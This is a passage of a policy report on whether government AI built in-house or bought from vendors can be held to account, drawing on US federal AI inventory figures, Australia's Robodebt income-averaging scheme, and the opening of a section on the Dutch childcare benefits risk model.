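# Government AI built in-house and bought from vendors: which can be held to account

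## What it means for a government to build or buy an AI system

Government agencies use automated and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to calculate benefits, flag suspected fraud, sort patent applications and answer questions from the public. They get these systems in two main ways. An in-house system is one for which the agency's own staff write most of the rules and code, even if it runs on commercial software. A procured system is one that a company designs or supplies under contract. Many of the best-documented examples come from welfare, and a good number of those follow fixed rules rather than learning from data. Both kinds raise the same questions about control and redress, so a comparison of building and buying has to include both.

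This report compares the accountability of AI systems written by the state and by vendors, meaning how easily each can be controlled, inspected and corrected. When a claimant loses a benefit, the agency sends the decision letter and must answer any appeal, whoever wrote the software. But the official who signed the letter may not know why the computer produced the figure in it, may have no right to inspect the software, and may be unable to change the calculation for future claimants without help from a vendor or a programmer in another ministry.

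### The layers of a system

An agency can build, buy or rent each layer of an AI system separately, so "build" and "buy" are poor descriptions of a whole system. A convenient division has five layers. The specification defines what the system must do, including how somebody turned the law into rules or targets. The data are the records the system processes and, if it learns, the past cases it learned from. The model or code does the calculating. Hosting means the machines that the system runs on. Daily operation is the work of the people who enter cases, act on the results, handle complaints and decide when to switch the system off.

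The specification is the easiest layer to overlook, since parts of it may never be written down. Suppose a statute reduces support for people who share a household. The program has to classify a student who comes home at weekends, or a lodger who eats with the family, as either part of the household or not. If neither the statute nor the contract settles the question, a programmer will, and that choice will apply to every case the program processes. Building a risk model, a statistical model that scores cases by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud, involves a similar choice, because somebody has to decide which past cases count as fraud before the model can be trained to detect more.

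Three invented examples fall at different points on the scale from building to buying. At a pensions office, staff lawyers and programmers write a program that calculates entitlements. A city buys a fraud-scoring product from a company that trained its risk model on cases from several clients. A tax authority sets up a chatbot. Its staff choose the documents, write the instructions and test the answers, but the sentences come from a rented foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model that developers use to build other tools.

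| Layer | Pension calculator | Fraud-scoring product | Tax chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agency | Mostly the vendor; the city sets the cut-off score | Agency, within limits that the model's maker sets |
| Data | Agency's own records | City's records, plus other clients' past cases | Agency's guidance, plus the model maker's training text |
| Model or code | Agency's code on a commercial database | Vendor | Rented model with the agency's code around it |
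| Hosting | Ministry's data centre | Vendor | Cloud company |
| Daily operation | Agency caseworkers | City investigators | Agency staff |

The pension calculator is an in-house system, and the fraud-scoring product is a procured one. The chatbot is a hybrid system because the agency built some of its layers and bought or rented others. Public employees run all three day to day, which is one reason they can look alike from outside.

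Real systems mix their layers at least as much. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces the supplier names that agencies entered for uses with a high impact on the public. The entry for one identity check on travellers lists the Japanese electronics company NEC as "NEC (algorithm only)". The Social Security Administration describes a tool for vocational assessments as partly contracted and partly in-house, with Microsoft and OpenAI as suppliers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses NEC technology in a law enforcement system called Mobile Fortify, but gets it through a sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, and has no contract with NEC for it. Anyone trying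 to trace an error in that system would have both agencies and NEC to ask.

Purchasing terms add some confusion. *Ways to buy AI*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers, lists off-the-shelf products, customised products and new "builds". A build is still a purchase, since the government pays a company to develop the system, so it would count as procured here. The guide adds that governments sometimes acquire AI without deliberately buying it, as a new feature in a service already under contract or through a grant or free pilot. The Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) makes a related distinction between acquisitions that federal agencies direct and those that vendors drive.

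How a government acquires an AI tool can determine how much scrutiny the tool gets. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They found that purchasing rules with cost thresholds let staff adopt free or cheap AI without the checks that a larger purchase would trigger. An agency that adopts a tool this way has hardly made a decision to buy, and may not have written a specification.

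### From accountability to three tests

People apply the word "accountability" to almost anything they like in a government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, an ombudsman, a superior or a journalist.

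On this view, account-giving usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and the forum may then reach a verdict. Scholars have disputed whether the definition must include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it must, because without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information, but he prefers the milder word "consequences". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anybody, yet they often obtain redress, and an audit office may expose waste that only parliament can act on.

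Bovens's definition excludes transparency and consultation, which often pass for accountability. An agency that publishes its source code gives a forum useful material, but nobody has held the agency to account unless a particular body examines the code and demands answers. Asking claimants' groups for their views before a launch may well improve a system, but those views are input to a decision, and accountability comes after the decision.

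A contract links two of these relationships, since the vendor answers to the agency and the agency answers to the court or the auditor. The agency is the forum in the first relationship and the actor in the second, and its explanation to the court can be no better than the one it gets from the vendor. A similar link can exist inside government, between a benefits department and the technicians who run its computers, though no company's commercial interests stand in the way there.

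An agency can explain and justify what an AI system did only if it knows what the system was supposed to do, and it can take responsibility for that only if it had a say in it. The test of accountability is therefore specification control, the power to decide, check and change what the system is supposed to do. An agency with this power can point to the rule it applied, name the person who approved it, and replace the rule if a judge finds it unlawful.

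A forum's questions depend on audit access, meaning what an inspector can obtain: documents, data, code, the model itself or the testimony of staff. Some of these are much more useful than others. An auditor can learn from a manual what the designers intended, but with the model can run a thousand test cases and see how it treats them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's 2015 account of accountability, which begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", often the hardest part when software is involved.

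Judgement and consequences lead to error correction, which means noticing a fault, stopping it, repairing the system and making good the harm. This goes somewhat further than Bovens's definition, in which the consequences fall on the actor. A minister's resignation does little for people who receive wrong bills if the program keeps sending them. Specification control also stretches the definition, since somebody has to exercise it before the event. It is best seen as a condition for giving a proper account later.

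A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. An agency that fully controls its own code may refuse to show it to anyone. A vendor may open its model to auditors but charge for every change they recommend and take most of a year to make each one.

Official reporting suggests that error correction is undeveloped. OMB requires agencies to state whether people can appeal against the results of any fully deployed "high-impact" use, roughly one in which AI output is the principal basis for an important decision. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reworks OMB's file, the 2025 inventory has 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16, reported one in progress for another 78, and gave no answer for 317. The missing answers don't prove that there is no appeal process, and some of these systems were not yet fully deployed.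 But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

### The usual case for each side

The argument for building in-house is that the agency owns the code and its people know the law. The agency doesn't have to negotiate for access to a program on its own server, and a policy officer who spots a mistaken rule can talk to the programmer. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Government by Algorithm*, a study by researchers at Stanford and New York University, argued that in-house expertise produces tools that suit complicated public tasks better and are more likely to comply with the law. Many such tools need what Oxford Law Blogs (2020), reporting on the research, called the "embedded expertise" of agency employees. For example, the Social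 Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for 30 common errors, a list that probably only people who had spent years reading such decisions could draw up. In-house skill also helps an agency judge what vendors offer. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government*, credited many of the most compelling federal tools to "public-spirited technologists" inside agencies. Public spirit is a limited safeguard, however. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch risk model for childcare benefits were both largely the state's own work, and both did serious harm.

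One argument for buying is that many public bodies cannot hire the people who could write these systems, while a company that sells one product to fifty agencies can spend more on testing it than any one of them could. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023), Senator Gary Peters told a US Senate hearing on AI procurement that working with private companies gives the government the most effective systems available. He also warned that vendors were inundating agencies with sales pitches, and that some purchased tools continue to change while in use. A contract gives an agency remedies that it lacks against its own staff. It can withhold payment, sue a vendor that fails to deliver, or hire a competitor. How useful these remedies are depends on the contract's terms and on vendor lock-in, a dependence on the supplier that makes switching or refusing terms impractical.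 Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, list lock-in among the chief failings of American federal practice, along with opacity to policymakers and the public. They trace part of the trouble to a statutory preference for private suppliers that goes back to 1979. They think this preference makes sense for office furniture, but want governments to rethink whether to make or buy tools that serve public functions.

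### How much governments build and how much they buy

Two well-known estimates of how much of its AI the US federal government builds or buys appear to contradict each other. Engstrom and colleagues found 157 uses of AI at 64 agencies and classed 84 (53%) as in-house. They presented this as a correction to a literature that they said had a "fixation" on private contractors. Three years later, Peters told a Senate hearing that agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. The statement gives no source for the figure, though Johnson and colleagues cite it as evidence that most government AI comes from private companies.

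The two estimates measure different things. Engstrom and colleagues searched the web agency by agency between January and August 2019, leaving out 21 military and intelligence bodies and every agency with fewer than 400 employees. They included uses that an agency had only considered for one of its core functions, and only 53 of the 157 were fully deployed. Peters was speaking of tools that agencies use. A search of public web pages also probably favours projects that agencies are proud of, since few agencies publicise software licences. Not all of the other 73 uses were purchases, because the researchers had separate categories for collaboration with universities or public competitions and for cases without data. Without a source for Peters's number, it is impossible to tell whether agencies had begun to buy more by 2023 or whether the two counts had different rules.

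Later data suggest that both could be roughly right. In the 2025 inventory, Brookings found that projects not yet deployed were split evenly between in-house development and contracting, while contractors had a part in 72% of deployed uses. A count that included many plans and pilots, as the 2019 one did, would therefore show a larger share of in-house work than a count of working tools. Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may have become more capable, so they build more of their newest projects themselves. Or they may be able to make prototypes but need a vendor to bring anything into regular service. One year's inventory is not enough to tell which is right, because it does not follow projects from prototype to deployment.

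The official totals have also changed. Martorana, then the government's chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that about 50% of the uses in the 2024 inventory were developed in-house and over 40% included custom code. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) counts 3,611 uses in the consolidated 2025 inventory, which OMB released on 14 April 2026. For most of these uses, agencies did not report who had developed the system. Among the roughly 1,600 for which they did, Brookings found that about 63% involved contractors, alone or with agency staff.

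The 63% includes mixed projects, and Martorana does not explain how the earlier figure treated them, so the in-house share did not necessarily fall from 50% to 37%. The blanks are a bigger problem, because contractors would have a part in about 28% of the inventory if every unreported use were in-house and about 84% if none were. The blanks are unlikely to be a random sample, since OMB does not require every field for every use and its requirements depend on a project's maturity and risk.

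OMB asks whether an agency purchased a system from a vendor or developed it under contract or in-house. Officials interpret the question differently, so even completed answers need careful reading. In the list that AI Analytics compiled, Customs and Border Protection reports Mobile Fortify as "Vendor Purchased", while Immigration and Customs Enforcement reports a system of the same name as a mixture of contracting and in-house work. One system reported as purchased has the Department of State as its vendor. The list covers the 115 high-impact uses for which agencies named a supplier: 75 purchased, 35 mixed, one in-house and four with no answer. The supplier given for the in-house system is "Python", a free programming language. Because the list leaves out systems without a named supplier, it cannot show what share of systems are built in-house, but it does suggest that hybrids are common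 among high-impact systems.

Changes in reporting can also outweigh changes in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a spokeswoman attributed the rise to fuller reporting of research and development and said there had been no major change in actual use. The inventory also leaves out much of what agencies buy. OMB lets them report twenty widespread uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code, because it considers listing every instance of AI in commercial software impracticable. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. At an event covered by FedScoop, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, to at least 10,000 employees.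 Such a chatbot might be the AI that a civil servant uses most, yet it may appear in the inventory only as a line in a general list. The true share of bought and rented AI is therefore probably higher than the 2025 figures suggest.

Governments below the federal level rely more on vendors than federal agencies do. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had no capacity to develop AI. Their sample leaned towards large cities. Smaller ones have fewer technical staff, so they presumably depend on vendors even more. Public bodies also tell the Open Contracting Partnership about buying off the shelf more often than any other route, and some said they felt they had no choice.

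## How an agency turns law into automated rules: Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, compared the earnings people had reported to it with tax office records, and demanded money from those who could not explain a difference. Its computer system applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The debts produced by the main rule, income averaging, were unlawful. The department had probably overpaid some of the people it pursued, but averaging could not show which ones.

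Public servants designed the system and no vendor owned its rules, so the case tests specification control inside government. The obstacles that kept officials from checking the averaging rule, or from dropping it once they had reason to think it wrong, came from the public service and the ministers above it.

### Who designed the system

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 traced the idea to officials in the department's Customer Compliance Branch, whose job was to find overpayments, according to *Robodebt*, a case study in an information-systems journal (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024). The department had used computers to match its records against other data since 1991, and against income-tax records since 2004. But officers still looked into the discrepancies by hand, and sent only about 20,000 compliance notices a year. Under the new system, the department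 expected to carry out 783,000 reviews a year. It would save much of the labour by making recipients find old payslips and type in the figures themselves, whereas officers had previously got this information from employers.

Charles McHardie, the department's acting chief information officer, told a Senate committee in 2018 that the department had built the system in-house in 2015–16, with 136 IT staff involved in some capacity, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Case Studies*. A team of compliance officers in Brisbane worked out the requirements with the IT staff in joint design sessions. They used the "waterfall" method, in which a team settles the requirements before building to them, and finished the analysis and design in October 2015, nine months before the online system went live. The government's Digital Transformation Agency had no part in the development. Human Services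 first asked for its advice in January 2017, about how to improve the screens.

The testimony mentions no outside firm as designer or builder, though it doesn't make clear whether any of the 136 people were individual contractors. ISIS, the benefits system that calculated the debts, dated from the 1980s and was bought from a single vendor. Robodebt still counts as in-house because the department's staff set its rules and ran the project.

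Clarke and colleagues found almost no mention of IT professionals in the official record. They suspected that public servants with little technical background had done most of the work, perhaps even the detailed design and coding. McHardie's evidence makes that unlikely. Many IT staff were involved, but the main inquiries recorded little sign that any of them doubted the averaging rule.

Outside organisations became involved mostly after the launch. Private debt collectors pursued about 306,000 of the debts. The department also used Data61, the data-science arm of the national research agency (iTnews, *DHS hired Data61 three times to help fix its robo-debt program*). The accounting firm PwC had a contract too, and its outcome is described below.

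Although the department built the system in-house, nobody could later say exactly what it had done. The Royal Commission engaged the consultancy Deloitte to reconstruct it, and published the result as *Use of data and automation in the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Deloitte's *Robodebt Process Maps* trace how data passed between the department and the tax office and was then used by the department to raise debts. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Deloitte partner Elea Wurth reported that the scheme lacked proper governance, controls and risk management. The commission warned that even Deloitte's maps might contain mistakes because of the department's "haphazard and inconsistent documentation of its processes", a passage quoted by Clarke and colleagues. The department alone controlled the specification, but apparently never documented it well enough for an outsider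 to check all of it.

### How income averaging worked

The benefits in question depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, and the payment fell once those earnings passed a threshold. Employers, however, had to give the tax office only a total for the financial year. To compare the two sets of records, the department had to turn an annual figure into fortnightly ones. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people involved in the scheme, sets out the procedure:

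1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax-office records.
2. It divided the total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared the result with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the averaged figure was higher, it invited the person to provide evidence against the inference that they had under-reported.
5. If the person failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

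Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly reports zero earnings for each fortnight on benefit. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 over the year. Dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so averaging wrongly assigns her A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in all.

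In the half of the year when she was working, averaging understates her income by the same A$13,000. This doesn't offset the overstatement, because she drew no benefit in those fortnights and so there is no payment to adjust in her favour.

The debt would be smaller than the A$13,000 of invented income, because a benefit normally falls by only part of each extra dollar earned. Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the department would demand A$5,525 from someone who owed nothing.

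Averaging works when earnings are steady. If the woman had earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming benefit and reporting nothing, the calculation would have been right. But only 2–6% of people on the two payments that made up most of the scheme had stable earnings, according to Clarke and colleagues. The law professor Terry Carney, a former member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady income. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) writes that the department made two legal errors besides averaging, because it made recipients disprove debts that it should have proved and had no real evidence for its decisions.

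Dividing by 26 is the simplest form of the calculation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in 2017 that the system averaged income over the period the employer gave for the job. Correct dates would have prevented the error in the example. Clarke and colleagues think the system very often used the wrong period, because employers had to supply only an annual figure.

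The request for evidence was supposed to catch such mistakes. Some letters concerned earnings from as far back as July 2009, and recipients had to get records from former employers, some of which had closed. The letters left out the dedicated helpline's number, and an official later told the Senate committee that this was deliberate. At first, people had 21 days to respond. Clarke and colleagues estimate that recipients could not gather acceptable evidence in about 80% of cases. If they did not reply or could not find a payslip, the result was the same as if they had admitted the debt.

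Officers had used averaging since the early 1980s, but the department's guidance treated it as a last resort and warned of difficulties where somebody had worked for only part of a year or had variable earnings. The new system made it the default. Such a change may take very little code, and a programmer working from the requirements could easily have seen it as automating existing practice. But it had a major legal effect, because an officer no longer decided whether averaging was suitable for a particular person. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

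### The legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

Two departments shared control over the rule. Human Services ran the payments and built the systems, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that the averaging plan "would not be supported by law" (quoted by Clarke and colleagues from evidence to the Royal Commission). The legislation based a person's entitlement on what they had actually earned, derived or received in the fortnight. An average was evidence of this amount only if something else showed that the person's earnings were regular.

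The advice had some effect at first. On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a brief to Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services. The Royal Commission read the brief as acknowledging that averaging would need a change in legislation. The brief linked averaging to a projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. Morrison authorised further work on 20 February, and on 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the part of Cabinet that decides on spending, approved the scheme. By then the proposal no longer mentioned averaging or the need to change legislation.

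The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled two Social Services officials, and through them their department. He told them the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would be central. After this assurance, Social Services dropped its objection, and the Cabinet paper went forward without a warning that the scheme might need new legislation.

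Ministers were badly placed to notice the legal problem. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget. Its members relied on summaries from the Department of Finance and usually paid little attention to the full proposals attached. The commission accepted Morrison's evidence that he had done the same, and thought it unreasonable to expect a minister to re-examine a legal point that departments had already signed off.

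Social Services had good lawyers, a correct legal opinion and the standing to object, but it could check only the scheme that Human Services described to it. An agency that relies on a vendor's account of its product is in much the same position. Social Services' policy officers could at least talk directly to the people designing the system, as in-house work is supposed to allow, but they got a false answer.

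### What inspectors could find out

Human Services introduced the scheme in stages. From July 2015 its staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, so the method was doing harm before it was automated. The department ran an online trial with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and fully automated the scheme that September. By Christmas 2016 newspapers were explaining what was wrong with averaging. A 2017 Senate inquiry, summarised by the policy library APO, found that the department had sent about 20,000 letters a week between November 2016 and March 2017.

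The department paused the system in January 2017. Within weeks it put a telephone number on the letters, accepted bank statements in place of payslips, extended the deadline to 28 days and stopped collecting money while a debt was under internal review. These improvements show that the department could alter its own system quickly, but it left income averaging unchanged.

The Ombudsman opened an investigation the same month. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reprints, officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, the department sent the 2014 opinion combined with a new one. The Royal Commission judged that the new opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.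 In a covering explanation, the department falsely said that Human Services had revised its plan since 2014 and that the earlier objection no longer applied. The department held back the instructions it had given its lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the two schemes were the same.

In 2015 Human Services persuaded Serena Wilson, one of the Social Services officials involved, that the scheme would be lawful by assuring her that it would not use averaging. She later discovered that it did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that instead of telling the Ombudsman what had happened, she supported Human Services' claim that the scheme was lawful. It also found that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to.

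In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislation and policy. The office was satisfied that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the recipient collected the right information and entered it properly. Clarke and colleagues point out that this ignores everyone who couldn't. The Royal Commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office for letting Human Services influence the report. The scheme resumed, and the department used the report to defend itself against the Senate inquiry.

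No trade secret or contract kept the facts from the Ombudsman. The important evidence was a few pages of legal advice and the instructions behind it, and the Ombudsman relied on the departments under investigation to hand over all of it. Inspecting the code would probably have made little difference, since nobody disputed that the system averaged income. The Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses to testify, found out much more. According to its account in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government produced more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence.

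Human Services hired PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. The contract provided for a final report, which might have supplied another outside view, but the department never received it despite paying in full. The Royal Commission found that PwC had substantially finished the report when Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, told one of the firm's employees in about June not to deliver it, and that the department then paid the rest of the fee. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction. The firm produced eight documents, none of which contained one, and the anti-corruption commission concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

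Other warnings didn't stop the scheme either. Clarke and colleagues count ten tribunal decisions against the department before March 2017. Each helped the person who had appealed, but the department didn't treat any of them as a ruling on the scheme, and it deliberately kept test cases out of the Federal Court. Evidence to the Royal Commission showed that in 2017 the tax office asked Human Services to "cease and desist" using taxpayer data for the scheme. Human Services ignored the request, and the tax office kept supplying the data.

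### The end of averaging and the cost

In 2018 a new head of Human Services, Renee Leon, asked the department's chief counsel whether the scheme was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security legislation. Social Services' own lawyers had given much the same advice five years earlier. On 6 November 2019 the minister told the department to stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Three weeks later, in *Amato*, the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

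About four in five reviews began after the problem had become public and the Ombudsman, the Senate and newspapers had begun looking into it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under later versions of the scheme.

Sources differ on how many people were affected. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, gives 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, while Clarke and colleagues put the number of people at 433,000. The government had to refund or cancel all A$1.751 billion of the debts, including A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people. Ministers had expected the scheme to save A$3.7 billion. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that it cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

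Refunds did not compensate people for the harm. A class action settled in 2021 led to payments of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the claimants' lawyers used this evidence to appeal against their own settlement. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, gives the new terms. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new compensation would average about A$3,800 each. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Some claimants will receive fixed payments by March 2027, but those who choose an individual assessment must wait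 until at least mid-2028.

Taxpayers bear these costs because there was no supplier to sue. Discussing another project, McHardie told the Senate committee that the department carries the risk when it builds a system itself. The same inquiry described how the tax office recovered its main costs from a contractor after storage failures took its systems offline in 2016 and 2017. But a contractor that had followed Human Services' instructions exactly would have had a strong defence, so a contract probably would not have shifted much of the bill for Robodebt.

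Consequences for individuals were slow and fairly light. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and a deputy commissioner eventually took over the case. The commission's March 2026 report found, on the balance of probabilities, that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and the commission did not refer them for prosecution because some of their most important admissions would have been inadmissible in court.

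### Which reforms have been carried out

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) contains two recommendations on automation and several on the Ombudsman. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It said people should have a clear way to seek a review, departmental websites should explain the automation in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

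Neither recommendation has produced a general law or an auditor. In November 2023 the government accepted every recommendation at least in principle and promised to develop a framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as before parliament on the day it was introduced. The Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" reform, so the government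 could argue that it has done what was asked.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the privacy legislation must include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). This tells people that automation exists, but it falls well short of opening the rules to experts. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) reminds officials who commission legislation that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. That reminder is useful for schemes that reach the drafters, but Robodebt never did because the officials behind it went ahead without legislation.

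The government has acted on two of the Royal Commission's recommendations about the Ombudsman's powers. Recommendation 21.1 was for a legal duty on departments, their heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. Recommendation 21.2 was for a new power to obtain information, modelled on one the Auditor-General has. In February 2026 the Prime Minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that both the duty and the power were in place.

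The department gave the same assurance about changes to the Cabinet process, which may matter more for specification control. A proposal must now state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question must go to ministers with it. Under this rule, the 2014 opinion should have reached the Expenditure Review Committee. An official could still claim that an old opinion concerned a different version of the scheme, as Social Services told the Ombudsman in 2017. The Royal Commission partly anticipated this problem by recommending that the proposal also state whether the government's central legal office had reviewed and agreed with the advice.

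Carney tested the reforms by imagining how the new institutions would handle a second flawed scheme. He concluded that people can again get individual errors corrected, but that the reforms do too little to prevent faults that affect everyone in a scheme. The ten ignored tribunal decisions illustrate why this matters.

### Whether any supplier would have done the same

Robodebt can be read as a political failure that reveals little about building and buying. On this reading, ministers wanted savings, officials gave them a scheme that promised savings, and any competent supplier would have programmed it as instructed. The Senate committee came close to this view when it called the project "a failure in policy conception and design". Research summarised in ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* also supports it. Australian governments had introduced new welfare compliance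 measures almost every year for decades, because the budget process made departments offset new spending. Human Services only delivered services, and had no other way to find the money.

Pressure to save money does not explain why nobody stopped an unlawful rule. Every official who gave evidence to the National Anti-Corruption Commission on the point said that Morrison had not told them he wanted to avoid legislation. The commission blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure from a senior executive and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law". The people who set the requirements had not properly involved their own department's lawyers. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, also places much of the responsibility for the illegality on senior officials and the heads of the legal teams. The commission thought that if anyone had obtained competent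 independent legal advice first, Cabinet would very probably not have approved the scheme without new legislation, if at all. A legal check on the specification is an ordinary administrative step that a government can take even under strong pressure to save money.

Politics explains the scheme's survival better than its origin. The objections were public by early 2017, and the Royal Commission found that the government of the day responded by attacking its critics in the media. The later government's formal response to the commission emphasizes this, though that government came from the party that had defeated the ministers involved.

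The other half of the objection, that a supplier would have done as it was told, is probably right. A company would have known less about social security law than Human Services did, and would have had a financial reason not to ask awkward questions. Vendors also built the system that Michigan used when it wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. A contract might have helped, because a supplier needs written requirements to set a price, and a document that plainly described averaging would have been harder to keep from Social Services. But Human Services would have written that document too, and could have been just as selective about who saw it.

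In-house development should have made the error easier to correct. Human Services could have stopped using averaging without a supplier's permission or a change fee. In early 2017 it rewrote its letters and changed its procedures within weeks, but it kept the averaging rule for almost three more years.

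## How an agency trains its own risk model: childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The averaging rule behind Robodebt fitted into one sentence, so a lawyer who got to see it could judge it. Between 2013 and 2019, Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax office, used a different kind of system, a risk model that scored applications for childcare and rent benefit by how much they resembled past applications that contained mistakes. Staff chose the facts that the model would consider and supplied the examples, but a statistical procedure, rather than a person, worked out how much each fact should count. To control the specification of such a model, an agency has to control the choice of facts and examples, and also decide how many high-scoring applications to investigate.

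The model is known for its part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay entire years of benefit over small mistakes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### How staff built the model

The Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the Dutch finance ministry, described the model in a 26 November letter to parliament, signed by state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen. Benefits staff developed it in 2013, and she mentioned no supplier. A separate program, built from the legislation, already calculated what each family should get. The model only selected which applications a person should check before the department paid.

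Staff first listed indicators, which are facts that might be linked to mistakes in an application. For rent benefit, these included the rent, the floor area and the other people living in the home. For childcare benefit, they included the type of care, the distance between home and carer, and the applicant's income, age, benefit debts and number of children. Staff then gave the model thousands of applications that reviewers had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect.

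The training procedure compared correct applications with incorrect ones. If mistakes were more common among families who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare, the model added to the risk score of every family beyond that distance. Other indicator values lowered the score. The procedure gave large weights to indicators that sharply separated the two groups and left out those that made no difference.

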